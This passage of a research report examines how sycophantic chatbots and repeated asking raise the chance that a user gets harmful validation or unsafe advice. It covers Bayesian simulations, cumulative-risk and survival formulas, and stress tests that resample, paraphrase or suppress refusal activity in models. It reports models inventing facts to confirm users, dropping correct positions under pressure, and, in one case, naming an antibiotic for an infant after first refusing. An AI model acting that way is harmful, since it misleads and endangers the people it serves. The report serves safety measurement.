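Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with 557 people and a puzzle about the numbers 2, 4, 6. Participants had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all the numbers were even. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot that replied with 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm the guess. Of the people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 in its ordinary form. Confidence rose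 about as much with ordinary GPT-5.1 as with a version instructed to confirm participants' guesses. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, so comparisons with it are somewhat less secure.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when a chatbot draws its examples from each user's own guess, each user grows more certain, but the average belief across many users does not change. Even a perfect reasoner would make this mistake if they mistook the examples for a fair sample.

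Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their simulated user begins undecided between a true and a false claim and updates by Bayes' rule. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When impartial, it reports one of the two at random. When sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent it. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100%, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false claim.

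With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became certain of something false. This was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half the users when all of them were. At that level the replies contain no information about the world, so users become certain of whichever opinion they voiced early on. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer people, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

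These users reason perfectly but falsely assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated warned users, who know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, and who try to work that out during the conversation. Far fewer of them became certain of the false claim, because there is a limit on how often a Bayesian can be misled. Going from 50% to 99% confidence in the claim multiplies its odds by 99, so at most about 1% of warned users can become that confident, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible.

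The warning worked best against the most sycophantic chatbots. When at least 60% of replies were sycophantic, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies. When the share was between 10% and 50%, false certainty remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, because enough replies were honest for users to keep trusting them.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts also reduced the danger but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to mention. Warned users were misled more by the flattering chatbot that was limited to true facts than by the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among real facts leaves less statistical evidence, so even a perfect reasoner would find it harder to detect.

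## From the failure rate per response to the chance of ever getting a harmful answer

If a chatbot's reply has a chance p of being harmful, it has a chance 1 − p of being safe. When replies are independent, the chance that k replies in a row are all safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The user's cumulative risk is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a language model that attempts a math problem k times and needs only one correct solution.

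Suppose 98.6% of replies are safe, a figure sourced in the section on asking again within one conversation. Then p is 1.4%, and the cumulative risk is 13% after 10 attempts, 51% after 50 and 76% after 100. These percentages illustrate the formula and don't forecast the risk of any product, because a real chatbot's failures are unlikely to be independent or equally common on every question.

For a few attempts, multiplying p by k comes close to the exact answer. Ten attempts at 1.4% each give 14%, while the exact figure is 13%. For 100 attempts, this shortcut gives an impossible 140%, because it counts later harmful replies to people who have already had one.

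Low failure rates are hard to verify. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many harmless test replies in a row a developer needs before vouching for a model. The developer needs 299 to have at most a 5% chance of vouching for a model that fails 1% of the time. But a user who asks such a model 50 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Keeping that risk below 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.02%, and verifying that rate by the same method would take about 15,000 harmless replies in a row.

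### How long the user persists

Few people decide beforehand how many times they will ask. A simple model gives each user a fixed chance c of asking again after a safe reply. The user gets a harmful reply on the first attempt with probability p, on the second with probability (1 − p)cp, on the third with probability (1 − p)²c²p, and so on. The terms add up to

p ÷ (1 − c(1 − p)).

This formula compares the two ways the search can end. On each attempt, the chatbot gives a harmful reply with probability p, or it gives a safe reply and the user gives up, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Otherwise the user asks again, with the same probabilities as before. The odds that the search ends in harm are therefore p to (1 − p)(1 − c). They are even when the user gives up after a safe reply about as rarely as the chatbot gives a harmful one.

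The table shows the results when p is 1.4% and every user stops at the first harmful reply.

| Chance of asking again after a safe reply | Average replies per user | Users who get a harmful reply | Harmful share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 9 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 42 | 59% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 71 | 100% | 1.4% |

Most of the increase comes near the bottom of the table, so a few very persistent users can account for most of the harm. Suppose 95% of users ask again half the time and 5% ask again 99% of the time. The average chance of asking again is then 52%, and the formula gives a risk of 2.9% for that average. The true share of users who get a harmful reply is 5.6%, and more than half of those users are in the persistent 5%.

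A constant c is a crude assumption. Some people tire after a few refusals, but others may grow more determined, and their risk would be higher than the figures in the table.

### Why a company's logs can look safe

The last column of the table never changes, as Wald's equation predicts. Since these users stop at the first harmful reply, nobody receives more than one. The average number of harmful replies per user therefore equals the share of users who get one, and both equal p times the average number of replies per user.

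In the bottom row, every user receives harmful validation, yet the failure rate in the company's logs is 1.4%. The rate would be the same if everyone had asked once, as in the top row, and only 1.4% of users had received a harmful reply.

Mathematicians know this result from a puzzle about families that keep having children until their first boy. Gerhold and Hubalek (2025), in *Unparalleled instances of prolifickness, random walks, and square root boundaries*, find the puzzle in an old article by Robbins and note that Google has used it as a job interview question. If boys and girls are equally likely at each birth, about half the children in a large population will still be boys, though many people expect the rule to produce more. In a list of all the children, family after family, each birth is still a fair coin toss, and the rule determines only where one family ends and the next begins.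 A user's stopping rule likewise determines only where one person's replies end in the log.

The row argument covers any rule under which every family eventually stops, such as waiting until boys outnumber girls by one. Wald's equation doesn't apply to this example because the expected family size is infinite, but the share of boys across many families still approaches half.

Averaging family by family gives a different number, just as averaging user by user does for a chatbot. Under the first-boy rule, the average share of girls per family is 31%, because half the families consist of a single boy. To find out whether every user received a harmful reply, a company has to count the users who got at least one, because it can't work this out from either kind of average.

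Wald's condition is that users decide when to stop based only on replies they have already seen. *Wald for non-stopping times* (Holroyd, Peres and Steif, 2014) states this by requiring a "stopping time". Users always meet the condition, but a log may not if people delete replies after reading them. If everyone deleted the refusals and kept the final yes, the log would show a failure rate of 100%.

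The pooled rate equals p only if all users face the same risk. In *Population implications of male preference*, Denton and Spencer attach the same condition to the claim that parents' rules for when to stop having children don't change the overall proportions of boys and girls. They trace this result to work by Goodman in 1961.

When some users face a higher risk than others, the logs make the chatbot look even safer. Suppose half the users have a 50% chance of a harmful reply at each attempt, the other half have a 1% chance, and all of them ask until they get one. A high-risk user needs two replies on average and a low-risk user needs 100. Together, one user of each kind adds an average of 102 replies to the log, two of them harmful, for a failure rate of about 2%. The rate among first replies is 25.5%. The logged rate is much lower because high-risk users soon stop asking, so most of the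 logged replies come from low-risk users' conversations.

Grech, James and Lauri (2018), in *On stopping rules and the sex ratio at birth*, describe the same effect in families. They assume the chance of having a boy varies between couples, with an average of 51.5% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. If couples stop at their first boy, those who tend to have girls have more children, so the share of boys would fall, but only to about 51% because couples differ so little. Chatbot users may differ far more. A company can avoid this distortion by also reporting the failure rate on first attempts only.

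### When a few questions carry most of the risk

The 51% figure for 50 attempts assumes that every question has the same 1.4% failure rate. In practice a chatbot may answer most questions safely every time and fail often on a few. If 14% of questions get a harmful reply 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 1.4%. But a user who asks one randomly chosen question 50 times has about a 14% chance of getting a harmful reply, and more attempts could not raise that chance above 14%.

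The table compares this case with the even one and with a smooth spread of risks. In the smooth case, half of all questions have a failure rate below 0.7%, a few have a much higher rate, and none has a rate of exactly zero. (The rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 35.2.) The average failure rate is 1.4% in all three columns.

| Attempts at the same question | Same risk for every question | Risk only in 14% of questions | Smooth spread |
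|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% | 12% |
| 50 | 51% | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 76% | 14% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 14% | 82% |

The differences follow from Jensen's inequality. For more than one attempt, the graph of 1 − (1 − p)^k against p rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the risk cannot exceed 100%. The average height of such a curve over several values of p is never greater than its height at the average p. Uneven risk can therefore only lower the cumulative risk for a given average failure rate.

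If everyone asks exactly 50 times, whatever the answers, they receive an average of 0.7 harmful replies each, whether the risk is the same for every question or confined to 14% of questions. With even risk, 51% of users receive at least one harmful reply, and those users average 1.4 each. If the risk is confined to 14% of questions, the same total goes to only 14% of users, who receive about five each. Fewer people are affected because each user counts only once, however many harmful replies they receive.

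There is good evidence that risk is uneven. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, with 100 replies to each prompt at temperature zero. Failure rates differed strongly between categories, and no model had a low rate in all of them. "Failure" included gibberish as well as harmful text, so the differences may not be the same size for harmful validation.

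A simple calculation from an average rate can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to someone who keeps regenerating the answer to one question. This objection is weaker when the user rewords the question, because Angell and colleagues found that a paraphrase can have a very different failure rate.

Suppose each rewording were a new question drawn at random from the mixture in which 14% of questions carry all the risk. Each attempt would then have a 1.4% chance of a harmful reply, and the risk after 50 attempts would be 51% again. Real rewordings keep much of the original meaning, so their failure rates are probably related, and the user's risk would usually lie between 14% and 51%. It could exceed 51% if the user learns which wordings work.

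The smooth column needs a separate explanation, because its risk keeps rising long after the others have levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this kind of growth. Earlier researchers had given models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems or harmful requests. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each attempt. Averaged over all the problems, however, success followed a power law:

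−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Once the average success rate is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of attempts at the whole set that would still have failed after k tries. That share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), which is much slower than exponential decay.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a curve appears when enough of the problems have a tiny chance of success. Specifically, the density of problems with a success rate of p must be proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems whose success rate is well above 1/k and few of those whose rate is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share with a rate below 1/k, which is proportional to k^(−b). Under some regularity assumptions, a power law in the average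 also implies this density of very hard problems.

In the smooth column, b is 0.5, so quadrupling the attempts halves the share of users who have not yet received a harmful reply. That share is 18% after 1,000 attempts and would be 9% after 4,000.

One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow this pattern. It complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed. Without requests that rarely succeeded to slow the average down, its success rate rose faster than a power law.

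A company cannot easily tell a failure rate of zero from a very small one. A question that gets no harmful reply in 1,000 tests might belong to the safe 86% in the second column or to the slow tail in the third. To address this, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to all the single-attempt rates, taking into account how many problems never succeeded in testing, and use it to predict the curve. On artificial data with a known answer, their method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the curve. The forecast still depends on the chosen distribution being right for rates too small to measure.

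### Attempts that depend on each other

In a longer conversation the model reads its own earlier answers and the user's objections, so the chance of a harmful reply can change from one attempt to the next. The appropriate measure is then the hazard, which is the chance that the next reply is the first harmful one, given that all earlier replies were safe. If h₁ is the hazard at the first attempt, h₂ at the second and so on, the chance of getting through k attempts safely is

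(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ).

Statisticians call this the survival probability, and subtracting it from 1 gives the cumulative risk. If the hazard is always p, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Small changes in hazard from one attempt to the next add up. If the hazard starts at 1.4% and grows by a tenth of its value at each attempt, the risk after ten attempts is 20%, compared with 13% for a constant hazard. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, the risk after ten attempts is 9%, and it never exceeds about 13% however long the user continues. A user who keeps asking forever is therefore not certain to get a harmful reply if the hazard falls quickly enough.

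Researchers can estimate the hazard from conversations even though many users leave early. In an invented example, 1,000 users ask once and 14 get a harmful reply. Another 486 give up, so 500 ask again, and ten of them get a harmful reply. Of the 490 left, 240 give up. The remaining 250 ask a third time, and ten get a harmful reply. The hazards are therefore 1.4%, 2% and 4%. The survival probability over three attempts is 0.986 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 92.8%, so a user who keeps asking until they get a harmful reply or have made three attempts has a 7.2% risk of getting one. Only 3.4% of the 1,000 users got a harmful reply, because most gave up before the third attempt, when the hazard was highest. The harmful share of all 1,750 replies was 1.9%.

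This method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues of up to ten turns, with the first unsafe turn as the failure. The method assumes that users who stop would have faced the same hazard as those who continue. That is doubtful, because those who continue may be more insistent or more convinced of a false belief. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a regression that gives each of 20 steps its own baseline hazard and estimates how the LLM and the experimental conditions change that hazard. A similar regression could account for differences between users, but only those that researchers can measure.

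Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, provide some evidence that the hazard changes during a conversation. They took factual questions that nine models had answered correctly and followed each with up to eight messages meant to sway the model, such as appeals to experts or to emotion. They timed the first wrong answer, which is a different outcome from harmful validation. Of 140 conversations held back for testing, 88 failed within eight rounds, on average at round 5.7. With a constant hazard and the same total number of failures, the average would have been about round 3.9, so failures were concentrated in the later rounds. But the messages differed from one another, so repetition alone may not explain the rise in hazard.

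A falling hazard is harder to interpret. In the earlier example with 50% and 1% risks, each user's risk stays constant, yet the share of harmful replies falls from 25.5% among first attempts to 17% among second attempts, 11% among third attempts and 1% among tenth attempts. By the tenth attempt, almost all the high-risk users have received a harmful reply and stopped. A company that plotted these figures might wrongly conclude that its chatbot becomes firmer when people persist.

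The same caution applies to one of Li and colleagues' findings. Sudden changes in wording between consecutive user messages were associated with a higher hazard, but a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower one. They suggest that models adapt as a conversation goes on. Selection could also contribute, since conversations that last many rounds may involve questions the model knows especially well. Li and colleagues adjusted for model, subject and difficulty level, but questions within a level can still differ.

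### One persistent user and many single attempts

The formula for k attempts also gives the chance that at least one of k users gets a harmful reply when each asks once. If p is 1.4% and 100 people each ask once, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful reply, but each person's own risk is 1.4%. If one person asks 100 times, that person's risk is 76%.

Discussions of safety at scale usually concern the first situation. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one in a million chance of a harmful reply. On average, the model produces at least one harmful reply a day. If the chance is exactly one in a million, the probability of at least one harmful reply on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. Broadwater calculates the average number of harmful replies by multiplying the volume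 of queries by the failure rate. That average doesn't depend on how evenly the risk is distributed or who sends the queries, although correlated failures can make the daily number vary more.

The number of people affected depends on both. In each row below, users send 100,000 queries regardless of the replies they get, and the chatbot produces 1,400 harmful replies on average.

| Who asks | Users who get at least one harmful reply | Risk per user |
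|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, once each | 1,400 | 1.4% |
| 2,000 people, 50 times each, same risk for every question | about 1,010 | 51% |
| 2,000 people, 50 times each, risk only in 14% of questions | about 280 | 14% |

A company that wants to limit the total number of harmful replies can use the average rate. To learn the risk to a user who keeps asking, it has to choose a number of attempts, repeat each test question that many times, and count the questions that get at least one harmful reply. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, calls for developers to report results at numbers of attempts fixed in advance. The number matters because the chatbots in the last two rows would look identical in a test with one attempt per question.

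## What models do when asked the same question many times

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. They worded the requests plainly, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of more than three million replies per model. A judge model trained for this task scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

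| Model | One reply at temperature zero | 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of replies, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. But the share rose steadily as the researchers drew more replies at the same temperature. Llama 3.1 8B started with fewer failed requests than Qwen2.5 7B but had more after 1,000 replies per request.

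The 74% does not measure the risk to any one user. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply each time it is asked, this test has a 63% chance of producing at least one, while someone who asks 50 times has a 0.5% chance of seeing one. The experiment shows that a model that refuses a request often still has a small chance of giving a harmful reply if asked again, but few people would ask often enough to get one when that chance is smallest.

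The requests also differed in kind from the frightened user's question about the family. Developers train models to refuse to help with crimes, but the question about the family calls for a careful reply rather than a refusal. The rate of harmful validation could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

### Estimating the chance of a very rare reply

Plain sampling wastes effort when harmful replies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains none about 90% of the time. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model, drew replies from it, and reduced the weight of each harmful reply to account for how much more likely the unsafe version was to write it than the original.

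Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The estimated chance of a harmful reply, from k replies by the unsafe version, is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k replies.

For example, the unsafe version might be 5,000 times more likely than the original to write each harmful reply, so each one counts as 1/5,000 of a reply. If 500 of its 1,000 replies are harmful, they add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original. In practice the ratio varies by reply, and the researchers calculate it from the probability of the reply under each version, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

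To make the unsafe version, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and partly suppressed it. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few replies get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore either blended the two models or had the unsafe version write the first few tokens and the original finish the reply. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

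Estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 replies. Neither method is exact for rare events. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Plain sampling of 10,000 replies also can't confirm a rate as low as one in eight million, the estimate for the request about xenophobia. The 1,000-reply estimates will usually miss any kind of harmful reply that the original model can write but the unsafe version almost never does.

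The researchers also used this method on their paraphrased requests, whose risk often differed from the original's by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from five in a trillion for the original wording to about one in 700 for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. The lower figure can't be checked, but the higher figures are better supported because plain sampling from the riskiest paraphrases did produce harmful replies sooner.

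Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest. If a share F of phrasings have a risk no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen phrasings exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 2% of phrasings exceed the level, 20 random phrasings have a 33% chance of including at least one of them. The predictions were accurate for this collection of requests, but a user who rewords a single question is choosing from a much narrower set, so the risk in that case would need a separate estimate.

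In a part of the study closer to validation, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 20 leading questions, and a judge model scored the replies for sycophancy and coherence. Llama gave arguments on both sides in one reply to a question about office hours and went along with the user's opinion in another, though agreement on that subject is unlikely to hurt anyone. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. But the researchers were testing the sampling method, and the published results give no overall rate of sycophantic replies.

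Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026) compares a typical short test with a longer one, using about 225 prompts and four models, including GPT-4o. In the short test, which drew three replies per prompt at temperature zero, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. The longer test drew 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates on the longer one, and their ranking changed. Temperature mattered less. In a preliminary run with one small model, 5.5% of replies failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at 1.0.

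Some of the change in ranking may come from the scoring, because the short test used a three-level scale that gave a refusal only half marks, while the longer one counted failures. Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates rose as the number of replies grew, and concludes that short tests underestimate risk. That doesn't follow for an average over independent replies, because an average of three replies is noisier than an average of 100 but not systematically lower. The share of prompts that have failed at least once, however, must rise with more replies.

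### False alarms from the judge

A test with thousands of replies per question also gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one reply judged harmful was about 42% by informal manual review, 50% with a language model as judge, and 100% with a check that only looked for missing refusal phrases. Some of the replies that the phrase check counted as harmful were incoherent.

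False alarms accumulate in the same way as harmful replies. In a calculation by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would flag 39.5% of perfectly safe requests at least once in 50 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe replies would flag 63% of these requests, a share close to the results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, which suggests that false alarms do not explain most of those figures. If false alarms were independent and equally likely on every request, the judge could have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies. The same rate would account for at most 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percentage points. This argument is weaker if Llama's replies are harder to judge, for instance because they more often open with a warning and then give general information.

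Mistakes by the judge also distort the average failure rate, especially when real failures are rare. If θ is the true failure rate, r the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate m is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would report about 1.1%, eleven times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) both describe a correction, which solves the equation for the true rate:

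θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

This recovers 0.1%, but only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. A developer who believed it was 0.9% instead of 1% would get 0.2%, twice the true figure.

The correction does not identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot show which questions received a harmful reply. When few replies are flagged, people can read them to find out. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends a similar check by experts before accepting a sudden rise in the measured rate, and notes that false alarms tend to be borderline material rather than harmless text. Reading only the flagged replies will not uncover harmful ones that the judge missed. The results barely change if the judge misses a random tenth of the harmful replies, but if it always misses one type of harmful validation, collecting more replies will not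 reveal it.

### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a test that asks current leading chatbots the same questions thousands of times and counts the responses that give harmful validation. The developers of closed models could use Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling on them, but outside researchers cannot, because it requires the model's files. The method would also need to be extended to cover models that reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues describe this extension but did not test it.

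Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026 they put 30 questions about suicide to five commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question 100 times in the ordinary app and 100 times through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. A judge model labeled a reply direct if it gave specific information on what was asked.

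Clinicians had rated six of the questions as very high risk to answer. In the apps, 4.6% of replies to these six were direct. Six questions and five chatbots make 30 pairs, and the published counts show how many of those pairs would have produced at least one direct reply after fewer attempts.

| Attempts | Apps | Apps, if all pairs had the same rate | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 25% |
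| 10 | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| 50 | 21% | 91% | 28% |
| 100 | 23% | 99% | 30% |

Risk varied widely between pairs. One pair produced 83 of the 138 direct replies in the apps, while for most pairs, asking 100 times made no difference. The apps gave over 80% fewer direct replies than the API, but seven pairs still had at least one in 100 attempts, compared with nine through the API. Four pairs had direct replies in both, five only through the API, and three only in the apps.

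Directness is only a rough sign of harm, and some direct replies also referred the user to crisis services. Four of the seven pairs had six or fewer direct replies, and some of those could be the judge's mistakes. But the judge found no direct replies among the 2,300 from the other app pairs, so it seldom mistook a refusal for a direct reply.

The nearest evidence on validation of a false belief comes from a smaller test. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Through the API at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 15 all 20 times and Grok 4 Fast answered 70 all 20 times. A user seeking agreement would have gained nothing by asking again, because Claude's answer never changed and Grok endorsed the claim the first time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused to give a number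 in 6 of 20 attempts and gave low scores in the others. Gemini 3 Pro always answered 15 through the API, but its answers on the website ranged from 15 to 60. The test covered only one claim, and newer versions of the models have since come out.

More recent models can also act safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next, at least in office work. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 110 ordinary tasks with a hidden danger, such as booking a meeting about an employee's performance without revealing the subject on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The researchers built the set from tasks that an earlier model had usually failed, so the results don't show how often these models fail on typical tasks. They are also weak evidence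 of how the models would answer a frightened user.

### How many safe replies are enough

Kaur's calculation for a 1% failure rate can also be applied to a rate of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate on a question is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 safe replies in a row. Even then, a user who asks 50 times could have an almost 5% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

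Those replies must all be to the same question. If a developer asks 3,000 different questions once each and sees no failure, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the developer has learned almost nothing about any particular question, because one in 2,000 could still fail every time. Testing each of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests to this standard would take about 940,000 replies, and more if any were harmful.

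A test that allows one harmful reply needs about 4,740 replies, and the developer has to choose between it and the shorter test in advance. Extending the shorter test to 4,740 replies whenever exactly one of the first 2,995 is harmful is also optional stopping, and it raises the chance of approving a model with a 0.1% failure rate from 5% to 7.6%.

### Averages, worst cases and curves

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to run each test several times and average the scores. It also suggests using at least 1,000 different items for tests with a single question and answer. Averaging serves the advice's purpose of making results easier to reproduce, but it does not measure the risk of asking repeatedly. That risk depends on how unevenly failures are spread across questions, as well as on the average.

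Researchers can combine the same replies in other ways, with very different results. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety on seven leading models, calculates failure rates by averaging three runs. To find the prompts that every model failed, it counts a model as failing a prompt only when at least two of the three replies are unacceptable. If each reply to a question has an independent 10% chance of failing, the average failure rate is 10% and the chance of at least two failures in three is 2.8%. A persistent user who asks up to three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one failure.

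No single number of attempts suits every user, so Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting results for several numbers of attempts, along with the failure rate per attempt and confidence intervals. Developers should also state whether the attempts repeat the same wording and whether testing stops after the first failure. Stopping early saves money, but it leaves too little data to distinguish a question the model fails once in 100 attempts from one it fails 83 times.

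Choosing those numbers in advance prevents selective reporting. In the suicide study, someone who reported only the results for one attempt could say that direct replies were 80% less common in the apps than through the API. A critic who reported only the results for 100 attempts could say that the apps still had seven pairs with a direct reply, compared with nine for the API. Both claims would be based on the same counts, and a curve from 1 to 100 attempts would show how both can be true.

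## Asking again within one conversation

Most of the tests described so far gave a model the same input repeatedly. When a user argues back instead of regenerating, the earlier refusal stays in the text the model reads and can influence its next reply.

### Consistency and accommodation

A chatbot that has already declined tends to decline again. In a post on how Claude handles suicide, self-harm and delusions, Anthropic explains that the model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it. Anthropic says changing direction is "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". If the chatbot has told the frightened user that the silences in the kitchen have ordinary explanations, it is more likely to give the same explanations when asked again.

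The user's persistence works against this. According to the same post, sycophantic models tend to abandon correct positions under pressure, and every objection adds pressure. A user can also persist more gently by rewording the question to seem harmless, as in "Why might a family stop talking when someone walks in?"

A chatbot's consistency with its earlier answers protects the user only until it first agrees. After that, a consistent model will agree again because the conversation already contains an agreement.

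### Three requests for medicine

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for medical help that a chatbot should not give and then asks twice more. They used 500 invented cases of serious illness, including dental abscesses, infected wounds and fevers in infants. A language model drafted the user's messages, and two physicians reviewed every case. In the first message, the user describes the symptoms, asks for a medicine and announces a plan to treat the illness without a doctor. In the second and third, the user pursues the same aim in another form, for example by asking what a doctor would give a different patient. The user never drops the plan or reports getting professional help. Jamil and Schmitt fixed all three messages in advance, so every model received the same ones regardless of how it answered.

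Eight models each responded in all 500 conversations, and GPT-4o labeled every reply. It labeled a reply safe if it refused, explained the risk or referred the user to a doctor. A reply was unsafe if it helped with the plan, for instance by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also contained a warning. A third label, "leaky", covered replies that revealed relevant information about medicines but helped less than an unsafe reply.

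In one conversation, a parent wanted to give antibiotics to a feverish eight-month-old before going to a clinic. Llama 4 Maverick declined to help. The parent then asked what a paediatrician would choose for another baby with the same symptoms, and the model named an antibiotic. It also answered when the parent asked how often and for how long babies usually take it. Such cases are closer to harmful validation than requests for help with a crime are, because an unsafe reply supports a plan that endangers the person asking or their child.

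Across all eight models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The table shows the hazard at each message, which here means the chance of a first unsafe reply.

| Model | First reply unsafe | Second reply unsafe, after a safe first | Third reply unsafe, after no unsafe reply | At least one unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 22% | 4% | 36% |
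| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 35% | 6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 44% | 8% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 58% | 23% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 63% | 21% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 66% | 47% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | 67% | 38% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 89% | 66% | 97% |
| All models | 26.4% | 53.7% | 16.6% | 71.6% |

Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at the second message. That left 1,350, of which 224 turned unsafe at the third. (These two hazards leave out 31 conversations that began with a leaky reply.)

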